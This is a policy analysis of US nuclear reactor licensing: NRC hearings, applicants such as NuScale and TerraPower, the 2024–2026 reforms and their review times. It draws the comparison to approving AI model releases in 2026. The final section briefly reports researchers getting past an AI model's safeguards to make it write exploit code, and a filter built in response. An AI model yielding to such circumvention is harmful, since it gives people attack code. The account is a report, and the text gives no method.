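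Both studies recommended that Congress abolish the hearing. Burdick and colleagues wrote for the contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory, which develops reactors and so has an interest in faster licensing. Bowen's co-author Stephen Burns is a more surprising critic, because he was one of the three commissioners who asked the questions at Turkey Point. A defender of the hearing could still say that the staff work more carefully when they know the commissioners will question them, and a count of changed findings would not measure that benefit. Under the streamlined procedure, TerraPower waited about three months between the staff's safety evaluation and the Commission's vote.

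### Four companies that applied

NuScale, founded in Oregon in 2007, applied to certify a small water-cooled reactor on December 31, 2016. The company said the application had taken more than $500 million and two million hours of work. The NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, but the agency then had to write the design into its regulations, which took until January 2023. If the NRC billed the average number of hours for its review, the fees would have been about a tenth of what NuScale had spent preparing the application.

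NuScale's first American customer was a group of local utilities, mostly in Utah, that planned six reactors in Idaho. In January 2023, the month of the certification, the expected price of their electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. In November the group and NuScale cancelled the $9.3 billion project because too few utilities had agreed to buy the power at that price. By then the NRC had approved a 50-megawatt version of the reactor, but the customers were waiting for a 77-megawatt version, which it didn't approve until 2025. Licensing may have contributed to the cancellation, since steel prices and interest rates rose during the six years of review.

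Oklo applied in March 2020 to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho. The NRC denied the application 22 months later, in January 2022, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which equipment mattered for safety. Oklo could apply again. Sam Altman, who chaired Oklo's board at the time, asked the Senate in 2023 to license AI developers.

The immediate reason for the denial was Oklo's own application. A critic of the NRC could argue that a small company with an unusual reactor had little guidance about how much evidence would be enough, while a company with forty years of experience would have known. This is a real advantage for incumbents, but clearer guidance would reduce it without abolishing the licence. Oklo also survived the denial. It raised about $306 million when it went public in 2024 and has since planned a much larger reactor.

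As a first step, Kairos Power applied in September 2021 to build Hermes, a 35-megawatt test reactor in Tennessee that is cooled by molten salt and produces heat but no electricity. The NRC issued a construction permit in December 2023, a little over two years later. The federal government had agreed to contribute up to $303 million as the company met set milestones. Nothing in this record suggests that the NRC held Kairos back, but a test reactor with a federal subsidy is an easier case than a commercial plant.

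TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a 345-megawatt reactor cooled by liquid sodium in Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to the NRC (2026), its staff accepted the application in May 2024 and finished the safety evaluation in December 2025, and the Commission approved the construction permit on 4 March 2026. At a ceremony that Madison attended, an NRC official said the safety review took 18 months, nine months less than planned, and came in 11 per cent under budget. The permit was the first in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

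The review was fast partly because TerraPower had submitted 15 topical reports before the application. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* also credits a thorough 14,000-page application and the plant's layout. TerraPower put the turbines and heat storage well away from the reactor, so the NRC staff could limit most of their safety review to a smaller area.

Few start-ups could copy TerraPower, which was 18 years old when it got the permit. Infobae's *Bill Gates inicia la construcción de un reactor nuclear* (2026) puts the reactor's budget at about $4 billion, of which the federal government will pay up to half.

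TerraPower has since had trouble elsewhere. It began construction in April 2026 (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026), but its main contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September, and TerraPower said it would invite new bids for the work (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). The company says it will still open the plant in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). It also has no secure supply of the more highly enriched uranium the reactor needs, which used to come mainly from Russia. In December 2022, before it had applied for the permit, TerraPower postponed the opening by at least two years for that reason.

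TerraPower still needs an operating licence. News From The States reports that it will apply for one in 2027 or early 2028. So far, fuel has delayed the project more visibly than the NRC has.

All four companies could afford to file an application, and three of them, or their customers, had large federal subsidies. Their cases therefore aren't evidence of what happened to companies that gave up before filing. Burdick and colleagues think the time and cost of licensing may stop some projects before they begin, but nobody has counted those projects. Rogers used FDA reclassifications to study missing medical devices, but researchers have no equivalent for reactors.

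### The lawsuit over small reactors

Bret Kugelmass founded the start-up Last Energy in 2019 to build 20-megawatt reactors in a factory. He chose ordinary water cooling and ordinary fuel because he thought a familiar design would be easier to license. In December 2024, Last Energy joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Nuclear Startup Suing The NRC Is Asking For A Permit* (2026).

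The lawsuit challenged a 1956 rule that requires a federal licence for every reactor, however small. The plaintiffs argued that the Atomic Energy Act covers only reactors that matter to national defence or to public health and safety. On that reading, the NRC would have no authority over a reactor too small to endanger its neighbours. According to CNA's *Valar nuclear startup partners with Nvidia on data center*, the plaintiffs wanted to give the oversight to individual states. By April 2025, Florida, Louisiana, the Arizona legislature and two more start-ups, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, had joined the suit.

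Kugelmass said the case would decide whether the NRC could charge "hundreds of millions of dollars in fees" where there was no safety concern. The NRC's table shows lower fees than that for one reactor. The most expensive design certification and the most expensive combined licence in the table would together cost about $147 million at the 2024 rate, and both were for much larger plants. A company's full cost of licensing, including its own engineers and tests, could well reach hundreds of millions.

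No court decided the question. The NRC asked for a pause to consider alternatives, the government began to rewrite the rules, and the states filed to withdraw. On 1 December 2026 the three companies settled. secwatch.observer's *Deep Fission, Last Energy, Valar settle NRC lawsuit* (2026), which summarises a filing by Deep Fission, reports that the case ended with prejudice, so the companies cannot bring the same claims again. They can still challenge the reactor rule the NRC is now writing. The NRC admitted nothing. It promised Deep Fission in a letter to work in good faith on a route to a licence, but no court can enforce the letter and it does not guarantee a licence.

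Last Energy had by then filed the first part of an application for an NRC construction permit in Texas, on 20 October 2026. It is also building a 5-megawatt version of its reactor at a Texas A&M University campus under a Department of Energy programme that does not require an NRC licence. Some reactors in the programme reached a chain reaction by its target date of 4 July 2026, but Last Energy's did not. According to World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026), the department approved the reactor's safety analysis in October, and the reactor must pass one more review before it can start. The company has therefore needed more time than it planned even outside the NRC's process.

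### Licences that nobody used

Critics sometimes say that the NRC has approved only two plants since 1989, the year it introduced the combined licence. If "approved" means licensed, this is wrong. Burdick and colleagues list combined licences for eight sites, with 14 reactors between them:

| Site | Reactors | Licence issued | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia | 2 | February 2012 | Built, now running |
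| V.C. Summer, South Carolina | 2 | March 2012 | Owners stopped construction in 2017 |
| Fermi, Michigan | 1 | May 2015 | Not built |
| South Texas | 2 | February 2016 | Not built |
| Levy, Florida | 2 | October 2016 | Not built |
| William States Lee, South Carolina | 2 | December 2016 | Not built |
| North Anna, Virginia | 1 | June 2017 | Not built |
| Turkey Point, Florida | 2 | April 2018 | Not built |

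Only two of the 14 reactors have produced electricity, which is probably where the claim comes from. That figure counts the reactors companies finished, and it leaves out those that went through the older two-step process, such as the two at Watts Bar in Tennessee, which got their operating licences in 1996 and 2015. It is also out of date, because the NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026.

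At six of the eight sites, a utility paid for years of review, got permission and did not build. The most obvious reason is the fall in the price of natural gas. The American benchmark price was almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008, when most of these companies were filing their applications, and about $3 ten years later. Demand for electricity had also stopped growing, and the overruns at Vogtle and Summer discouraged the other utilities.

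Even when a company never used its licence, the NRC's delays may have kept it from building. A company that applies when gas is expensive and gets its answer when gas is cheap might have built a plant if the answer had come sooner. Duke Energy ended its construction contract for the Levy reactors in 2013, three years before the licence arrived, and cited the NRC's delays as one reason, along with a change in Florida's rules on charging customers for the plant. But a faster decision might also have led to a repeat of Summer, where companies spent billions of dollars on reactors they never finished.

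### Whether the incumbents gained

If licensing had protected the incumbents, they should have sold more reactors, or made more profit on them, than they would have without it. The record of American orders makes that hard to believe. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, all from established manufacturers, and then ordered none for about 30 years. Four American companies sold large reactors in the 1970s, but by the 2000s only Westinghouse and General Electric still did. Westinghouse, which had the best-selling design under the combined licence, went bankrupt while building it.

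Utilities that already owned reactors might also have gained if the difficulty of building new ones kept electricity scarce, because existing plants are cheap to run, at an average of $33.74 per megawatt-hour in 2024 according to Pielke. But other companies could build gas plants instead. Since 2000, gas has risen from about 16 to about 43 per cent of American electricity generation, while nuclear power has fallen from 20 to a little under 19 per cent. Cheap gas lowered the price of power so much that some owners closed working reactors early, including Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 2013 and the surviving unit at Three Mile Island in 2019.

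Pielke thinks federal regulation helped gas outcompete nuclear power. He says a reactor's environmental review took three to five years, compared with 12 to 18 months for gas, and that reactor builders had to document every weld and cable. By his account, the quality rules alone add 15 to 25 per cent to construction costs. If he is right, companies outside the nuclear industry gained most from nuclear regulation.

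His comparison has weaknesses. He found no academic study of the subject, so he relies on policy reports, and several of the estimates are his own. He also compares the NRC with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, although states approve most gas power plants. Licensing fees explain very little of the price difference between nuclear and gas plants. An average design certification and an average combined licence together cost about $90 million, which is $41 per kilowatt for a plant of Vogtle's size. By Pielke's figures, Vogtle cost about $15,700 per kilowatt, so a gas plant would still have been far cheaper even if the NRC had charged no fees.

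A rule can favour incumbents, shrink the whole industry, or do both. Suppose that without a licensing requirement, incumbents would sell six reactors a year and entrants four. If the requirement cuts entrants' sales to one and raises incumbents' to eight, incumbents are protected from competition and have good reason to lobby for it. If it halves everyone's sales, incumbents are worse off and still have 60 per cent of the market. If it leaves only two sales, both by incumbents, their share rises to 100 per cent but their sales fall by two-thirds.

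The years of the combined licence most resemble the last of these outcomes. All 14 licensed reactors used designs from Westinghouse or from General Electric and its partners, so new entrants had no share of the market. But only two of those reactors were completed, and one of the two incumbents went bankrupt. Market share alone would suggest that the incumbents were protected from competition, even though sales show that the industry was declining. The NRC may not have kept new companies out, since most of today's start-ups had no finished design to submit during those years.

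The permits the NRC issued in 2026 do not show a preference for incumbents. The first went to TerraPower. The second went to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, for a small reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* notes that the utility had not announced a start date for construction. The third went to the start-up X-energy's project in Texas, and the NRC (2026) describes it as the first permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. Two of the three designs came from newer companies, TerraPower and X-energy, although both companies had federal support and neither was small.

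Whether licensing would protect AI incumbents depends heavily on whether customers could turn to unlicensed alternatives. Reactor owners could not charge more for their power, however few competitors the NRC licensed, because gas plants sold the same electricity without an NRC licence. Licensed AI developers would likewise have little power to raise prices if the licence covered only the most capable models and slightly older or smaller ones could do most jobs without one. But if the licence covered every model that a hospital or bank would want to use, the few companies that held one could raise their prices and gain from licensing in a way that Westinghouse never did.

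## What changed when the NRC was told to decide faster

Congress told the NRC to speed up in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, and President Trump did the same in an executive order in May 2025. The agency's decisions on construction permits in 2026 took 14 to 22 months, and it now charges developers of advanced reactors less than half its normal rate. It has also lost senior staff, and nobody has yet finished a reactor that it approved on the faster schedules.

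### The ADVANCE Act

For a start-up, the most useful part of the Act is a discount on review fees. In October 2025, the hourly rate that developers of advanced reactors pay for certain kinds of NRC work fell from the full $318 to $148, according to NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Finalizes FY 2025 Fee Rule with Significant Break* (2025) describes a review that would cost about $9 million at the full rate and just over $4 million at the reduced one. American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the NRC announced a new reduced rate of $154 and a new full rate of $337.

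At those rates, a review of 100,000 staff hours would cost an advanced-reactor company $15.4 million instead of $33.7 million. If the company spends $2 million a month on everything else, the saving would cover about nine months of that spending. But if fees are a tenth of the cost of preparing an application, as they may have been for NuScale, halving them saves only about 5 per cent of that cost.

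Companies that have not yet applied will lose the discount in 2030, although talks before an application can last for years. The Breakthrough Institute's *Implementing the ADVANCE Act* supported the discount but objected that the NRC's draft rule defined the eligible companies too narrowly.

Congress exempted some other costs from fee recovery entirely. The Federal Register's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) includes the cost of reviewing an early site permit for a demonstration reactor on an Energy Department site or a site critical to national security. Early site permits have cost $12 million on average. The Act also provides prizes for technological advances, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). A prize normally goes to a company that has already succeeded, so it helps less than a lower fee if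 the company is running out of money during the review.

Section 501 of the Act requires the NRC to work efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025 the agency changed its mission statement to include enabling civilian nuclear technology. The legal test for a licence stayed the same, but the new mission could affect decisions that the test leaves open. An examiner deciding whether to request another experiment now has a reason to consider the downsides of delay as well as the chance of an accident.

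The Act also required the NRC to review its licensing process. The staff have since begun cutting their estimates of how long a review will last and how many hours it will need by at least 15 per cent, so a review they would have scheduled for 20 months is now scheduled for at most 17. By the end of November 2025, the agency had completed 30 of the 36 actions it was tracking under the Act, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

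### Executive Order 14300

Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he complained that the NRC's hourly billing and long reviews maximised its fees while holding back nuclear power. Applicants do pay more for a slow review, but fees are unlikely to be the NRC's motive, because under fee recovery, billing applicants for more hours reduces what it needs from the annual fees on running plants.

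The order gives the NRC 18 months to make a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year for an application to keep an existing reactor running. The clock starts at the first step the regulations require and stops only if the applicant fails to do its part. The NRC's earlier schedules were not binding, but Trump told it to enforce the new deadlines by capping the hourly fees it can recover.

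Suppose fees for a review are capped at $10 million and the staff do $13 million of work. The NRC cannot bill the applicant for the last $3 million, but the applicant still cannot build until the Commission decides. The deadline limits delay, but the order does not make approval automatic when time runs out. An official who lacks evidence near the deadline can approve the reactor anyway, refuse it, or decide that the applicant is at fault and pause the deadline. How safe the deadline is depends on which of these the official chooses.

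Trump also ordered a complete rewrite of the NRC's regulations. The agency had nine months to propose the new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them. He wanted fewer changes to a reactor's design once construction had started, a way to license many small reactors quickly, and new radiation limits. The NRC was to cut staff, although it could add people to license new reactors.

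Companion orders let the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land for military bases and AI data centres, and an official told reporters that the NRC would have no direct role, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run very small reactors at its bases, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports. A start-up can now build its first reactor, and perhaps find its first customer, without an NRC licence, but it will still need one to sell reactors to ordinary power companies.

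### The rules that are finished

The NRC finished Part 53, a new optional licensing route for reactors of any technology, on 25 March 2026, about 21 months before the deadline Congress set. It relies much more than the older routes on probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. If a pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails one time in 1,000 when needed, engineers would expect to lose both about once in 100,000 years, provided no single event, such as a fire, can disable both. A company using Part 53 can base its safety classifications, emergency plans and security plans on such estimates, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in an April 2026 article on Mondaq.

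The rule on generic environmental findings took effect in May. National Law Review counts 17 issues that still need a separate study for each project, including endangered species and whether the region needs the power. The NRC expected the rule to save about 6,000 staff hours per application. At the reduced hourly rate, that would save the applicant about $924,000.

On 22 October the NRC finalised a rule on reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised as demonstrations. If a start-up measures how its fuel heats up in a government-sponsored test reactor, it can now use those measurements in its application for a commercial licence, but it has to identify every difference between the two plants that could affect safety, such as stronger earthquakes at the commercial site. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes the accompanying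 guidance, which took effect on 23 November.

The rule on contested hearings, published on 3 November, sorts cases into three tracks with limits of 18, 12 and 6 months. The 18-month track is for new reactor designs, and the 6-month track is for simple changes to a licence. The NRC expects even the complicated cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months, according to National Law Review (2026). By comparison, opponents of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida had kept their case going for seven years.

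Much of the time saved comes from starting hearings earlier. A hearing used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review, but it will now begin soon after the licensing board accepts that there is an issue to dispute. *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the NRC's general counsel expects hearings to finish no later than the staff's review. Opponents may therefore have to argue their case before they can read the staff's full safety evaluation. After public comments, the NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which would have made it harder for small local groups to take part.

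The agency has also made smaller changes. A design certification now lasts 40 years instead of 15. The NRC also trimmed its aircraft-impact requirements, which had once delayed Westinghouse's AP1000 by more than three years.

### The rules that are not

POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that by May 2026, a year after the order, the NRC had finished five and proposed seven of the 27 rules it planned in response. The NRC normally completes three to six rules a year, so Trump had asked for four and a half to nine years of work in 18 months.

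The largest proposal, 553 pages long, came out on 1 July. It would revise Parts 50 and 52, the older licensing routes, and much else. The measures that matter most for reactor costs concern changes during construction. The NRC would need a stronger reason to order a change to a certified design, and companies could depart from some details of an approved design without asking for an exemption. According to Power Magazine, the NRC now accepts that some of the changes it had to approve at Vogtle may not have mattered for safety.

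A second proposal from the same day would rewrite the rules on radiation. A third, called Part 57, would create a simple licensing route for very small reactors with no more than ten tonnes of fuel. To use it, a company would have to show that the radiation dose at the edge of its site would stay within one rem, roughly what an average American receives from natural sources in three years. The NRC has also proposed its first rules for fusion machines.

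The NRC proposed its 553-page rule more than four months after the order's deadline for proposals. In July its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commissioners would probably review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027. That timetable puts the agency's most important rule past the November deadline. Nieh had already conceded in May that some rules would be late because the staff had to address public comments and the White House had to review the drafts.

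### Planned and actual review times

The NRC approved one reactor design in 2025 and issued three construction permits for commercial reactors in 2026. The planned times below come from the NRC's December 2025 figures.

| Application | Planned time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| NuScale, 77-megawatt design (2025) | 24 months | 22 months for the safety review |
| TerraPower, Wyoming (March 2026) | 27 months | 18 months for the safety review, about 22 to the Commission's vote |
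| Tennessee Valley Authority, Clinch River (September 2026) | 17 months | 14 months to the permit |
| Dow and X-energy, Texas (November 2026) | 18 months | About 18 months to the permit |

All four met their schedules, but some of the margins depend on which milestone and which schedule one uses. The NRC says it reviewed TerraPower's reactor nine months early, which is true of the staff's safety review. The Commission's vote came five months ahead of the original plan but about three months behind a shorter target the NRC set in July 2025, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026). World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports the agency's claim that it was four months early on Clinch River, but the margin was three months by the agency's own earlier schedule.

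The Texas permit took as long as planned, but that was less than the 30 months that Dow, a chemical company, had warned approval could take when it announced the application in April 2025 (Dow (2025)). Approval was faster partly because the NRC chose a shorter environmental study, called an environmental assessment, over a full impact statement. The NRC finished the assessment in under a year, whereas full statements for commercial reactors had taken three to six years, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*.

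It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to Trump's order, because the NRC was already finishing reviews ahead of schedule before he signed it. The staff reviewed the first Kairos test reactor in 18 months instead of the scheduled 21, and the second in 10 instead of 14, partly by reusing environmental work from the first. TerraPower's review had been under way for a year when Trump signed the order. The two permits issued since September are better evidence that the order sped up reviews, because the NRC did nearly all of the work on both under the new deadlines.

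These times also leave out years of preparation. X-energy began talking to the NRC about its reactor in 2018, seven years before the application. The Tennessee Valley Authority had held an early site permit for Clinch River since 2019, and its reactor is partly based on a larger design that GE Hitachi had developed and licensed. Talks before an application are voluntary, so they do not count towards the 18 months. A deadline gives the agency an incentive to encourage more of them, so a company could wait just as long overall even if the official review gets shorter.

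All three permit holders still need an operating licence, and the 18-month limit hasn't yet faced that test.

An AI model could be outdated after even a 14-month wait. Its developer could shorten the wait by agreeing on the tests with an agency before training the model, much as reactor companies use topical reports, but the agency could not check the results until the model existed.

### Who has gained so far

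The companies behind the three permits are large or well funded. The Tennessee Valley Authority serves seven states, and in 2020 the Energy Department chose TerraPower and X-energy for a programme in which it planned to invest $3.2 billion. X-energy had raised about $1.1 billion from private investors by April 2025.

Owners of existing reactors have also gained. In the year after the order, the NRC renewed 18 operating licences, covering about 17 gigawatts of capacity. It finished one of those reviews, for the Robinson plant, in less than 12 months. These owners can keep selling electricity from plants they have already built, while a new company must still raise the money to build its first plant.

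Smaller companies may benefit later. Blue Energy, which wants to combine gas and nuclear power in Texas, filed the first part of an application in September 2026, and Last Energy filed one in October. But electricity demand from data centres is growing and the government is spending heavily on new reactors, so more companies might have applied even under the old rules.

It is too early to know whether the reforms will make any reactor cheaper. TerraPower has started building, but the other two permit holders have not. The Tennessee Valley Authority is still negotiating over who will share the cost of Clinch River. It has $400 million of federal support for a project that could cost billions, and it expects to start selling power in December 2033, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*. Dow has not committed to its project and will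 consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. It must finish more engineering before it can build, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*.

The rules the NRC has finished so far may also not save much money, because most of them shorten the wait before construction. The measures aimed at the more expensive delays during construction are mainly in the rule that the NRC has not finished.

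### Fewer experienced examiners

The NRC is trying to do this extra work while staff leave faster than usual. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". He warned that the remaining staff would eventually be asked to do more than they could. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

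Experience matters most when a reactor is unfamiliar. A new examiner can check that an application contains a fire analysis, but someone who has reviewed ten of them is more likely to notice that the analysis relies on workers closing a door they usually prop open. If the senior examiner has left, the junior one may miss the problem or ask for a lot of extra information to be safe. Losing experienced staff can therefore make reviews slower as well as worse.

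The missed date for the reactor rule may be a sign of strain. The NRC has also extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee to June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA, though that extension could have other causes.

To cope, the agency has moved people from lower-priority work to the new rules and created a separate office for advanced reactors. Staff use AI tools to sort public comments, look for precedents and compare documents. Nieh is asking whether the NRC can pay technical staff more, as some financial and energy regulators do. None of this replaces people who have left with thirty years of experience, but higher pay might persuade others to stay.

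### The safety objection

Critics think the NRC is getting faster partly because it is becoming less independent. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf blame pressure from AI companies that want electricity for their data centres. They argue that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify weaker nuclear regulation, and that the public would face more radiation risk without a clear benefit. They also object to companies writing licensing documents with language models, because engineers are supposed to work through the safety case themselves to learn how a plant could fail.

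Much of their criticism concerns radiation. Regulators have long assumed that any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. If a certain dose causes one extra cancer among 100 people, then a hundredth of that dose would cause one among 10,000. This assumption led to the principle that companies should keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. If a cheap steel plate would halve a worker's dose, the company should install it.

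Trump's order calls the assumption unscientific and points out that it can lead companies to guard against less radiation than people receive from nature. In July the NRC proposed dropping the principle and relying on numerical limits, while keeping the existing dose limits. Guerra and Khlaaf respond that nobody has a well-tested replacement. The disagreement is hard to settle because cancer is so common that a few extra cases from a very small dose would be almost impossible to detect. A fixed limit is easier for a company to plan for, since an inspector cannot keep asking whether the company could reduce exposure a little further.

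When the NRC proposed its October rule on demonstration reactors, opponents including the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York feared that it would weaken civilian oversight. Commenters pointed out that the military may classify its data, and that its reactors may have different standards for acceptable risk and for containing radiation. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently, and added wording to confirm that applicants must meet the same safety standards as before.

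That reply is hard to reconcile with the order behind the rule, in which Trump told the NRC to look only at the new risks of a commercial plant and not to revisit those the two departments had already addressed. If NRC staff doubt the Energy Department's analysis of a fuel leak, they may check it again under the rule, but the order discourages it. The critics' fear will be justified if examiners routinely accept such analyses without checking them.

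The NRC is also narrowing the work of its outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A rule due to take effect in February 2027, unless it draws serious objections, would focus the committee on new or unusual safety issues and end its routine reviews of licence renewals and the NRC's safety research. The NRC estimates the total savings at $16.1 million, or about $390,000 a year by one of its methods. That is small compared with the agency's budget of $971.5 million, so the case for the change depends mainly on saving time. The committee's chairman supports the rule.

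Nieh denies that the agency is cutting corners. "We are not rushing our work," he told reporters in May, adding that the technical basis for many of the rules had been in development for more than a decade. That is plausible for Part 53, which Congress requested in 2019, but less reassuring for the radiation rules, where the NRC is reversing a principle it had defended for decades.

Accident records will not settle the argument soon. Suppose a careful review produces reactors that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident per year, and a hasty review makes that risk ten times higher. A hundred of the more dangerous reactors would still have a serious accident only about once a century. Faster reviews could therefore look successful for decades even if they were much worse, so people who want to judge them will have to examine the NRC's analyses before the reactors are built.

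## What happened when the US government began approving AI model releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration took less than three weeks to clear each of two new AI models for general use, although Congress had passed no law requiring the administration's consent. By comparison, Trump has given the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The two AI cases came closer to release approval than anything the United States had tried before, so they are early evidence on whether such approval protects the largest developers.

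### The executive order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

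The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow their releases.

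A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

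The Commerce Department was using its power over exports. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the letter to Anthropic was new in treating an AI model as an item the department could control and in treating use of the model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was generally not an export.

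The department acted after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and because the government did not publish its letter, outsiders had little to check the company's account against.

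On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, interrupting programmers who use Fable for ordinary work.

### OpenAI's staggered launch

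On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI announced a limited preview the next day and said the government had requested it. Officials approved the preview customers one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

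Federal testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given the company a "green light" (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

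The White House announced at the start of August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders have learned about the framework from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. A mix of officials, rather than one agency, would review the models.

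In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement with Trump on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement is voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry.

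CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on deadlines at a White House meeting on 3 December. They have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. None of these steps requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model.

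### Whether this was licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step does. The administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and Conner sees that withdrawal as an implicit threat to every other developer.

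The White House disputes this. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. By this account, the tests and meetings were voluntary, and the June order rules out a mandatory licence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the action against Anthropic before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments did not need to review it, because an is-informed letter does not go through the same process as a licence application. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

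The White House has a good case on the law, at least for GPT-5.6. Nobody has identified a rule that would have stopped OpenAI from launching on 26 June. But Kessler's answer makes it hard to call the framework voluntary in practice. A company that expects an export ban if it refuses a request has good reason to wait until officials are satisfied, whether or not they call this permission.

Anthropic's case is different because the company had already released its models when the letter arrived. It legally needed a licence, but only to serve foreign nationals, and the effect was closer to an emergency shutdown order than to a check before release. An opponent of prior approval could support an emergency shutdown power and still object to how officials handled GPT-5.6.

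### How long the companies waited

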